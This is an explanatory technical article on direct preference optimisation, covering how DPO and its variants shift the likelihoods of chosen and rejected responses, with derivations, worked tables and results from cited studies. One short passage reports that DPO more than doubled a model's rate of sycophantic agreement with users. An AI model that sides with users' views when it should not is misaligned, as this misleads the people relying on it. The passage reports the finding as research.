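# Direct preference optimisation in text and multimodal models: how training changes the likelihood of chosen and rejected responses

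## What does preference training change in a model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model judged to be better. Training makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have since extended it from text models to models that read or generate images.

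Preference training changes how likely the chosen response is relative to the rejected one, so it can widen the gap between their likelihoods and still leave both responses less likely than before. Understanding how this happens takes some background on how a model assigns probability to text and on the training methods that came before DPO.

### The probability of a response

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model assigns probabilities to the next token. A neural network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. A matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary turns that list into a score for each token. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, so a token can gain probability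 only if others lose it.

The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of its token probabilities, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place. Writing π for the model:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A product of several hundred numbers below one is awkwardly small, so researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This is the log-likelihood of the response:

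log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

Every term in the log-likelihood is zero or negative, so the sum falls as the response gets longer. If a model gives each token in a 300-token response a probability of 0.5, each term is about −0.69 (the natural logarithm of 0.5), the log-likelihood is about −208, and the probability of the response is around 10⁻⁹⁰. Even a good response can have a probability this low, because the total probability is divided among the many ways to word an answer of that length.

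Small changes per token also add up. If training raises each of those 300 probabilities from 0.50 to 0.52, the log-likelihood rises by about 12 and the response becomes nearly 130,000 times more likely, though it is still extremely improbable. Longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods simply because they contain more tokens, so a response with a log-likelihood of −200 is not necessarily better than one with −400. The change in a single response's log-likelihood during training is usually more informative.

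### Learning from examples and learning from comparisons

Preference training normally starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In SFT, developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model to raise the log-likelihood of those responses. The loss, which training minimises, is the negative of their average log-likelihood. SFT cannot use bad responses as examples of what to avoid. As *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, it raises the likelihood of every target response regardless of quality, which is why developers usually filter out the poor ones first.

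A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. For the prompt "How many moons does Mars have?", the chosen response might name Phobos and Deimos, and the rejected one might claim that Mars has a single moon. The label only ranks the two responses, so both could be excellent or both could be poor.

People ranked the responses in the early pipeline of Ouyang and colleagues. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists the narrow population of those labelers among the pipeline's limitations. Many developers now use another model to rank responses. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), an open model family from the Swiss AI Initiative, the developers generated responses with 24 models of very different sizes. A large language model then scored each response from one to five on truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The developers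 paired the highest-scoring response to each prompt, as the chosen one, with the lowest-scoring, as the rejected one, which gave about 246,000 pairs.

Developers can also build preference pairs without a judge. For its reasoning model in *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI took the chosen responses from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a related model with 0.6 billion, expecting the larger model to generally do better. Further SFT on the larger model's responses had made the institute's own model worse. Pairing the same responses with much weaker ones still produced a useful training signal, so the contrast between the two evidently carried information that imitating the larger model did not.

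How preference pairs are made can affect behaviour that nobody set out to train. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with the user's view when it should not, more than doubled after DPO. Training only on pairs from the strong-and-weak-model recipe led to a higher rate than training only on pairs judged by a GPT model.

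Preference pairs also differ in whether their responses are on-policy, meaning generated by the model being trained, or off-policy, meaning written by other models or by people. The model may assign quite a low probability to off-policy responses before training.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

The older way to use preference pairs has two steps. Developers first train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high rewards. *Large Language Models* describes the pipeline of Ouyang and colleagues, in which the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) used the scores to update the language model's weights.

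To get from rankings to numbers, the first step needs an assumption about how rewards relate to preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

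The function on the right is the sigmoid. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the response with the higher reward a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model to make the preferences in the data probable under this formula. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards, not their level. DPO makes the same assumption, so its loss also depends only on the difference.

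In the second step, a language model trained to maximise the reward model's scores without constraint can end up producing responses that score well but that people dislike, because the reward model is only a rough fit to a limited set of comparisons. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the language model, called the reference model, and penalise the trained model for moving away from it. *VaPR* (2025) notes that the reference model is typically the model as it stood after SFT. *S2H-DPO* (2026) describes the penalty as a way to avoid overfitting to the preference data.

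The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a given prompt:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), over responses y drawn from π

It equals zero when the two models agree on every response and is positive otherwise. Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no". If the reference model gives each 50% and the trained model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. Exchanging the two models would give about 0.51, so it matters that the average runs over the trained model's own responses. The full aim of the reinforcement learning step is then to maximise

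average reward − beta × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where beta is a constant that developers set. A large beta holds the model close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further for the same gain in reward.

This procedure requires a separate reward model and newly generated text throughout training. DPO drops the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, with a loss that compares the two responses' log-likelihoods under the model being trained and the reference model. In its original form, it generates no text during training.

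### Models that read images

A vision-language model is a language model that receives an image as part of its prompt. An image encoder, usually a transformer network, divides the image into patches and turns them into vectors. A connector, often a small network, converts those vectors into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes them together with the text. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this design in the Qwen2.5-VL models, where the patch vectors sit in the context just as the embedding of any other token would. Mistral AI built the models in *Ministral 3* (2026) in a similar way, with a frozen encoder of 410 million parameters and a newly trained connector for each model. The output is still text, generated one token at a time, so the formulas above still apply if x stands for the image and the written prompt together.

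A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact although neither its input nor the world supports it. For a vision-language model, the word mostly refers to statements that conflict with the image, such as mentioning a cup on an empty table or calling a red car blue. Such statements can still have a high log-likelihood, for example because cups on tables are common in the model's training text. Reducing hallucination is a common reason to apply preference training to these models.

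### DPO beside reinforcement learning today

Most reports on open models from 2025 and 2026 describe training with both DPO and reinforcement learning, but the order varies. The Allen Institute placed DPO between SFT and reinforcement learning, while observing in *Olmo 3* that most recent work on reasoning models had left preference training out. The Apertus developers ran it after reinforcement learning, using text-only pairs even though the model also takes images and audio. The smaller model's average benchmark score rose from 49.3% to 54.8%, and the larger model's rose from 55.3% to 61.2%. Among vision-language models, *InternVL3.5* (2025) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) both describe mixed preference optimisation followed by reinforcement learning. NVIDIA's version adds to the DPO loss a second loss on the quality of individual responses. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025)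 lists SFT, distillation from a stronger model and reinforcement learning, with no separate DPO stage.

There are few direct comparisons. In *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025), a vision-language model reached an average score of 0.740 on four benchmarks after SFT and then DPO on 129,000 examples. When DPO was replaced with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt, the best score was 0.757, with 70,000 examples. With 129,000 examples GRPO scored 0.746, so its advantage over DPO in this experiment was small.

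The source of the responses may matter more than the choice of loss. Online DPO samples new responses from the model throughout training and has a judge rank them. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places this method between ordinary DPO and reinforcement learning. The Apertus developers tried both kinds of DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model and measured IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. Ordinary DPO left the score almost unchanged (80.2 before, 80.0 after), while online DPO raised it to 86.1, about level with the 85.8 from reinforcement learning. Mistral AI also uses online DPO and reports that it beats both SFT and ordinary DPO on human preferences.

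A model can get worse even as its preference loss falls. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that AMD's first DPO run converged but left the model less accurate on benchmarks than it was after SFT. The developers suspected load balancing, which spreads work across the model's many sub-networks, because the same recipe had worked without this problem on a model that had no such sub-networks. When they turned load balancing off, DPO improved the responses and preserved the model's reasoning.

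### Six quantities, and a puzzle

The table shows what DPO does to a pair of responses in an invented example with beta at 0.1. The trained model starts as a copy of the reference model, so the implicit rewards and the margin start at zero.

| Quantity | Definition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-likelihood | log-probability of the whole chosen response | −200 | −210 |
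| Rejected log-likelihood | log-probability of the whole rejected response | −205 | −235 |
| Log-likelihood gap | chosen minus rejected log-likelihood | 5 | 25 |
| Chosen implicit reward | beta × change in the chosen log-likelihood since the reference model | 0 | −1 |
| Rejected implicit reward | beta × change in the rejected log-likelihood since the reference model | 0 | −3 |
| Reward margin | chosen minus rejected implicit reward, or beta × change in the gap | 0 | 2 |

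The implicit reward serves the same purpose as the reward model's score in the older method. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a margin of 2 means the chosen response is preferred with a probability of 88%, up from 50%. The training worked by that measure, but the chosen response has lost 10 units of log-likelihood, which makes it about 22,000 times less likely than it was. The margin is positive only because the rejected response fell further. The DPO loss would be the same if the chosen response had risen to −195 and the rejected one had dropped to −220, because the gap would still be 25 and the margin still 2.

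The invented numbers follow a pattern seen in practice. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which the chosen and rejected responses both tended to become less probable during training, while the gap between them grew. They call the chosen response's drop in probability "likelihood displacement". Since probabilities must sum to one, the probability lost by the two responses goes to other responses, which nobody has labelled.

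## What does the DPO loss ask the model to do?

For each preference pair, the DPO loss depends only on how far the gap between the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses has moved from its value under the reference model. A model can therefore reach a low loss while the chosen response becomes less likely, as in the invented example above, and even while the rejected response remains more likely than the chosen one. Both follow from the derivation of the loss, which starts from the KL-penalised reinforcement learning objective and eliminates the reward model algebraically.

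### From a penalised reward to a loss on pairs

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with the usual aim of the reinforcement learning step, the average reward minus beta times the KL divergence. Both parts are averages over the trained model's own responses, so they combine into one. Writing r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, the model π should maximise

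average of { r(x, y) − beta × log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] }

Dividing by −beta turns the problem into minimising

average of log { π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta)] }

This is almost a KL divergence between π and a second distribution, in which each response has its reference probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. The only obstacle is that these products do not add up to one. Their sum over all possible responses is the normalising term, or partition function:

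Z(x) = sum over all y of π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/beta) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, training can reduce only the KL divergence. This reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* is the best possible model.

An invented prompt with only three possible answers shows what this optimum looks like. Here beta is 0.5.

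| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Reference probability × e^(reward/beta) | Probability under π* | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 20% | 1.478 | 80% | 0.69 |
| B | 0 | 30% | 0.300 | 16% | −0.31 |
| C | −1 | 50% | 0.068 | 4% | −1.31 |

Z(x) is the sum of the fourth column, about 1.85. Answer B loses nearly half its probability, even though it is better than C, because A is better than both. So if B were preferred to C in a training pair, the chosen response would become less likely at the exact optimum. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds beta × log Z(x), which is 0.31 here.

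The next step turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = beta × log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + beta × log Z(x)

The first term is the implicit reward. In the table, it equals the true reward minus 0.31 for every answer. For a real language model nobody can compute Z(x) exactly, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 300 tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and the term with Z(x) is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels. (It does not cancel when the two sides of a comparison have different images, a complication for vision-language models.) With σ for the sigmoid function, what remains is

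P(chosen preferred) = σ(implicit reward of chosen − implicit reward of rejected)

For B and C the difference is −0.31 − (−1.31) = 1, the same as the difference in their true rewards, and the probability is 73%.

Finally, Rafailov and colleagues' method puts the model being trained in place of the unknown π* and adjusts its weights to make the observed preferences as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss, averaged over the pairs:

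loss = −log σ(reward margin)

reward margin = beta × (gap under π − gap under π_ref)

At the start of training, when every margin is zero, the loss is log 2, or 0.693.

The DPO loss has no KL divergence term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only implicitly, through the reference model. Reinforcement learning estimates the divergence on responses that the model currently produces, whereas DPO compares the trained model with the reference model on the responses in the dataset. The DPO loss therefore does not directly penalise shifts in probability among other responses.

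### The gradient and its weight

The gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest as the model's weights change, and training moves the weights the opposite way. For one pair it is

−beta × σ(−margin) × [gradient of log π(chosen | x) − gradient of log π(rejected | x)]

A training step therefore combines a push to raise the chosen log-likelihood with a push of the same coefficient to lower the rejected one. The factor σ(−margin) is the probability, according to the current implicit rewards, that a judge would prefer the rejected response. It starts at 0.5 and is 0.88 at a margin of −2, 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.007 at a margin of 5. Pairs that the implicit rewards rank wrongly therefore have the most influence, and pairs that they already rank correctly by a wide margin have little. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simpler method without this weight, the language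 model could degenerate.

Even with equal coefficients, the chosen response's likelihood can rise less than the rejected response's falls, or not rise at all. Both gradient terms act on the same network weights, so a change that makes one response less likely can also make the other less likely. The factor σ(−margin) does not correct this, because it depends only on the margin.

### Two models with the same loss

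Suppose beta is 0.1 and two training runs start from the same reference model. The chosen response becomes less likely in one run and more likely in the other.

| | Chosen log-likelihood | Rejected log-likelihood | Gap | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −105 | 5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Model 1 | −110 | −135 | 25 | 2.0 | 0.127 |
| Model 2 | −90 | −115 | 25 | 2.0 | 0.127 |

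The chosen response is about 485 million times more likely under Model 2 than under Model 1, yet both models have the same loss and the same factor σ(−margin), 0.12. A third model with log-probabilities of −300 and −325 would also have a loss of 0.127. A developer who watches only the loss or the margin can't distinguish these models.

This follows from the cancellation of Z(x). Preferences do not determine the level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it also leaves the optimum π* unchanged, and that exactly one of the reward functions that differ only in this way has the form of an implicit reward. In theory, the level of the implicit reward is therefore fixed, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one.

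That requirement determines the level only if the rewards of all the responses are known. Suppose the data for the three-answer prompt compare only B and C. A model that gives A, B and C probabilities of 80%, 16% and 4% fits the comparison perfectly, and so does one that gives them 1%, 81% and 18%, because B is about 4.4 times as likely as C in both. B started at 30%, so its probability has fallen in the first model and risen in the second. Without a comparison that involves A, the preference data don't favour either model.

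### A low loss with the rejected response still ahead

The reference model can also favour the rejected response. Suppose it gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −130 and the rejected one −100, a gap of −30. Training moves them to −120 and −110, a gap of −10. The gap has risen by 20, so with beta at 0.1 the margin is again 2 and the loss 0.127. The rejected response is still about 22,000 times more likely than the chosen one.

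Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two measures of accuracy in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, meaning that the margin is positive. Ranking accuracy is the share in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. The model above gets the pair right by the first measure and wrong by the second. Chen and colleagues consider ranking accuracy more important in practice because people sample responses from the model itself, not from its ratio to the reference.

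They also work out how low the loss on a misranked pair must go before the model ranks it correctly. If the reference model favours the rejected response by c units of log-likelihood, the loss for that pair must fall below −log σ(beta × c). With beta at 0.1, this threshold is 0.47 for c = 5, 0.049 for c = 30, and about 0.00005 for c = 100. A pair that the reference model already ranks correctly stays in the right order whenever its loss is below 0.693.

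In their experiments, few misranked pairs changed order. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each on a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs had changed order when the validation loss was at its lowest. The loss fell mostly because the gap widened in pairs that were already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

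Public models did no better. On the Alpaca Farm validation data, Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracies of 40% to 42% for Zephyr, Tulu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat. The accuracies were low partly because chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their log-likelihoods. Dividing each log-likelihood by the response's length raised the accuracies to 53% or 54%, barely above chance.

To find out how much accuracy the objective itself allows, they calculated where perfect training would lead. If a fraction α of judges prefers the chosen response, then at the optimum

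π*(chosen | x) / π*(rejected | x) = [π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x)] × [α / (1 − α)]^(1/beta)

When three out of four judges prefer the chosen response and beta is 0.1, the last factor is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, which adds 11 to the gap. Perfect training on this objective would therefore rank correctly any pair with a reference gap above −11 and leave the others misranked. For the same four models, without the length adjustment, the median accuracy under perfect training was 93% to 99% across a range of beta values, much higher than the accuracy the models actually had.

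Better rankings might not have made the models more useful, since a model could rank existing responses well but write poor ones. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They compared it with the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline. The two rose together early in training. As the weights moved further from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

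These results cover models from 2024 and earlier with up to 7 billion parameters, and the training runs used a single dataset. Later work suggests that the problem persists and that the choice of responses affects it. Chen and colleagues recommended better reference models and training on fresh responses from the model itself, as the Apertus developers later did with online DPO. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) varied only the rejected responses, using incorrect answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter source. A 14-billion-parameter student solved 63.1% of coding problems when the rejected answers were less likely under the reference model, and 61.9% when they were more likely. Cai, Zhu and colleagues attribute this small difference to likely errors sharing more features with the correct answer and so providing less contrast. The result is also consistent with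 the earlier finding that DPO makes little progress on pairs where the rejected response is much more likely than the chosen one under the reference model.

### Are DPO and reinforcement learning equivalent?

Rafailov and colleagues present DPO as optimising the same objective as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that this is true only if the RLHF optimum gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. The gap at that optimum is

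gap under π* = gap under π_ref + (reward of chosen − reward of rejected) / beta

This is the logarithm of Chen and colleagues' formula, with the reward difference in place of the judges' vote. The condition fails when the reference gap is so negative that the second term can't make up for it. The earlier example has a reference gap of −30 and a true reward difference of 2. The second term adds 20, which leaves a gap of −10 at the optimum. Even perfect reinforcement learning would leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one, because the KL penalty outweighs the gain in reward.

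Yang and colleagues say that the two methods then have different targets. Reinforcement learning stops at a gap of −10, while the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows. They define an "undesirable solution space" of models whose gap is larger than the reference model's but still negative. Training can stall there because the factor σ(−margin) shrinks as the gap approaches zero. In the example, this factor falls from 0.5 to 0.05 by the time the two responses are equally likely.

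The stall is a real risk, but the claim about equivalence is too strong. According to the same paper's appendix, the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whatever the sign of the optimal gap. The proof that DPO and RLHF diverge depends on labels that always favour the same response. If 88% of judges prefer the chosen response and 12% the rejected one, and the data include both kinds of label in those proportions, the average loss is lowest at a margin of 2. The gap is then −10, as in RLHF. With one-sided labels, DPO pushes the gap past the RLHF optimum even for pairs that the reference model ranks correctly. The condition therefore identifies cases where the optimal model under both methods gives the rejected response a higher probability, rather than the point at which the methods diverge.

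Such cases may be common. Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with beta at 0.1. The reward term added 0.2 to the gap on average, while the reference gap had a standard deviation of about 47. An average of 0.2 implies a reward difference of 0.02, which under the Bradley-Terry model would mean that judges preferred the chosen response 50.5% of the time. That is implausibly close to chance for a dataset of deliberate comparisons, so the rewards were probably on too small a scale for this calculation. The 45.5% is better read as roughly the share of pairs that the reference model ranked in the wrong order.

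Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation, adds a term to the RLHF objective that favours a larger gap on the preference pairs. In the resulting loss, the margin must exceed an offset before the loss falls below 0.693:

loss = −log σ(margin − offset)

offset = gamma × [1 / π_ref(chosen | x) + 1 / π_ref(rejected | x)]

where gamma sets the strength of the constraint. Taken literally, the offset is unusable for long responses. At a log-likelihood of −100, the reciprocal of the probability is about 10⁴³, so a working version presumably rescales the probabilities. Yang and colleagues also derive a variant whose offset depends on the reference gap instead, which avoids the difficulty, but they have not tested it.

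On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the main constrained method reached a win rate of 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, its length-adjusted win rate was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO. Further tests used a reference model deliberately made worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data. DPO's length-adjusted win rates then fell to between 15% and 17%, while the constrained method's were between 24% and 28%.

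Another variant replaced every negative reference gap with zero and otherwise used the ordinary DPO loss, so a pair's margin was positive only if the model ranked the pair correctly. This variant scored 23.9%, well below the constrained method's 34.0% with the same judge. The constrained method's offset evidently does more than remove negative targets, but the experiments do not isolate what else it does.

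### What the derivation assumes

Some of the derivation's conditions have little to do with the amount of data. The Bradley-Terry model must describe the judges' preferences, so the judges cannot prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The reference model must also give every response a probability above zero, which the softmax function ensures.

A more demanding condition is that the model can represent any distribution over responses. The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each response separately, as long as the probabilities sum to one. In a real network, all responses share the same weights, so an update for one pair also changes the probabilities of responses that nobody compared.

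The original procedure draws both responses in a pair from the reference model. Developers who reuse public datasets often can't do this, because other models wrote the responses. In such cases, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on the chosen responses and used it as the reference, which reduces the mismatch without removing it. In their most controlled experiment, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO had access to the classifier's scores. Most preference datasets have no known reward, so this kind of check is rarely possible.

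Coverage is a harder problem, because the derivation recovers π* in full only if the data determine the reward differences among all possible responses. Yang and colleagues extend their equivalence result from pairs to whole distributions only when the comparisons for each prompt form a connected graph, meaning that a chain of comparisons links any two responses. A dataset with one pair per prompt links only two responses and does not determine the relative probabilities of the others. It also does not determine the combined probability of the two, which is why Model 1 and Model 2 can have the same loss.

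The labels also omit information that the derivation uses, namely the probability that judges prefer one response to the other. Chen and colleagues point out that most datasets contain only one person's choice or the majority verdict, so a single label looks the same as unanimous agreement. In their formula, this sets the preference probability α to 1, and the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected response's becomes infinite. The loss for that pair therefore keeps falling as the ratio grows, and no finite ratio minimises it.

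## How far does the gap grow, and what stops it?

When the labels always prefer the same response in a pair, the DPO loss has no minimum, so the gap can keep widening for as long as training lasts. The widening slows as the factor σ(−margin) in the gradient shrinks, but it doesn't stop. Contradictory labels, a different loss or ending the run can stop it. How fast the gap grows in practice is less settled, because the simplest theory predicts much slower growth than researchers have measured.

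### One pair over time

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, start with a model that can give only two responses, one chosen and one rejected. Such a model needs just two scores, and the softmax function makes the log-likelihood gap equal to the difference between them. Let g be the change in the gap since the reference model, so that the reward margin is beta × g. (Their paper calls g itself the margin.) A training step with learning rate η raises the chosen score by η × beta × σ(−beta × g) and lowers the rejected score by the same amount. For very small steps, and with time in units that absorb the factor 2η, this gives

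dg/dt = beta × σ(−beta × g) = beta / (1 + e^(beta × g))

The right-hand side gets smaller as g grows but never reaches zero, so g has no resting point. Starting from g = 0, the solution satisfies

e^(beta × g) + beta × g = beta² × t + 1

Once g is large, the exponential dominates the left-hand side, and g is approximately (1/beta) × log(beta² × t). The table shows how slowly g then grows when beta is 0.1.

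| Change in the gap (g) | Reward margin | σ(−margin) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 272 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.12 | 839 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.05 | 2,209 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 15,241 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00005 | 2.2 million |

Eventually, each further 10 units of gap multiplies the total time by about 2.7.

This model cannot show likelihood displacement because it has only two possible responses, so any probability the rejected one loses must go to the chosen one. The equation therefore describes the gap and not the two log-likelihoods behind it. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is no longer a sufficient description once probability goes to other responses.

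### IPO has a resting point and SimPO does not

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's sigmoid with a squared error:

IPO loss = (g − 1/(2 × tau))²

Here tau sets the strength of the KL penalty, as beta does in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) attributes IPO to Azar and colleagues, who argued that dropping the separate reward model also removes a source of regularisation, so DPO may give nearly all probability to one response. IPO instead maximises the probability that a judge prefers the model's response, minus the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains that this probability cannot exceed one, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the penalty.

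Multiplying the IPO loss by tau², which changes only the time scale, gives the equation that Xu and colleagues solve:

dg/dt = tau − 2 × tau² × g

The speed at which the gap g changes is now linear in g and reaches zero at g = 1/(2 × tau). The gap widens below that value and narrows above it, and its distance from that value shrinks exponentially. With tau at 0.1, the gap settles at 5, where the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times what it was under the reference model.

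A fixed change in the gap doesn't guarantee the right ranking. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference gap is below −1/(2 × tau), a model with zero IPO loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability. A fixed change also doesn't prevent the chosen response from becoming less likely. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls the ratio of the two probabilities but not how far each one moves from the reference model.

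Simple preference optimisation, which *SimPO* (2024) introduced, drops the reference model and divides each log-likelihood by the length of the response in tokens:

SimPO loss = −log σ(beta × chosen log-likelihood / chosen length − beta × rejected log-likelihood / rejected length − gamma)

In SimPO, the constant gamma, known as the target margin, only shifts the sigmoid. The loss therefore continues to favour a wider gap even after a pair has passed the target. Without a reference model, the trained model can also drift further from its starting point. When Xu and colleagues trained on 500 mathematics problems, their measure of divergence from the starting model grew 214-fold under SimPO and 2.6-fold under DPO.

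### Flipped labels and label smoothing

Now suppose that a fraction ε of the labels for a pair favours the wrong response. The correct labels widen the gap and the flipped ones narrow it, so on average

dg/dt = (1 − ε) × beta × σ(−beta × g) − ε × beta × σ(beta × g) = beta × [1 − ε − σ(beta × g)]

This is zero when σ(beta × g) equals 1 − ε, in other words when the model's implied preference matches the share of labels that favour the chosen response. Solving for g gives the resting point:

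g = (1/beta) × log((1 − ε)/ε)

With beta at 0.1 and 5% of labels flipped, DPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 10 × log 19, or about 29. This optimal gap is finite and positive for any fraction of flipped labels ε between 0 and 0.5, and it grows without bound as ε approaches zero. IPO has a finite optimal gap even without flipped labels, so flipping only shifts it from 1/(2 × tau) to (1 − 2ε)/(2 × tau). With tau at 0.1 and 5% of labels flipped, it falls from 5 to 4.5.

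Label smoothing produces the same equation without any wrong labels. Each pair's loss becomes a weighted average of the loss for its label and the loss for the opposite label:

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε) × log σ(margin) − ε × log σ(−margin)

Researchers call DPO with label smoothing conservative DPO, or cDPO. With smoothing, the loss for every pair is lowest at a finite gap, whereas flipped labels have this effect only on average. In most datasets, each pair appears with only one label, and a large network can learn the wrong labels. The gap for a mislabelled pair then grows without limit in the wrong direction.

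### Testing the predictions

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, with verified correct and incorrect solutions. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, and set both beta and tau to 0.1. After 2,000 steps, DPO had widened the gap by 1,540, while under IPO the change in the gap fluctuated around the predicted 5. Runs on other datasets gave the following final values.

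| Training data | DPO | DPO, 10% flipped | IPO | IPO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 11,600 problems | 465 | 44 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K, 7,000 school mathematics problems | 257 | 41 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| MBPP, 374 programming problems | 160 | 46 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| AIME 2024, 30 competition problems | 15 | 8.8 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Six other models with 4 to 7 billion parameters showed the same contrast, with final gaps of 204 to 629 for DPO and 0.5 to 7.2 for IPO. The evidence is strong that IPO keeps the gap small, but weaker that the gap settles at exactly 1/(2 × tau), since several runs ended much closer to zero than to the predicted 5. In runs with tau set to give predicted gaps of 50, 25, 10, 5 and 2.5, the measured gaps were 45.9, 26.2, 8.0, 3.3 and 4.9.

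DPO's final values also depend heavily on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in seed ended at 152, 348, 785 and 2,219 after 1,000 steps.

The clearest test of the noise formula used the 500 MATH problems again.

| Labels flipped | Measured change in the gap | Formula with beta = 0.1 | Formula with beta = 0.1/4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,041 | no limit | no limit |
| 5% | 114 | 29 | 130 |
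| 10% | 97 | 22 | 97 |
| 20% | 64 | 14 | 61 |

Flipping 5% of the labels cut the final value by almost 90%. The formula predicts the correct order, but its values are about a quarter of those measured. Xu and colleagues therefore replace beta with an "effective beta", which they fit to the run with clean labels and reuse for the noisy runs. With this single constant, the formula comes within 14% of all three measurements.

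### Why 1,000 is too large for logarithmic growth

A change of 1,041 at a beta of 0.1 gives a reward margin of 104, which makes the factor σ(−margin) about 10⁻⁴⁵. Under the single-pair equation, reaching that margin would take about 10⁴⁷ units of time. Using the effective beta reduces this to about 4 × 10¹³, which is still far too long for a run of one or two thousand steps. The published fit therefore treats the time scale as a free parameter too, but explains only 85% of the variance.

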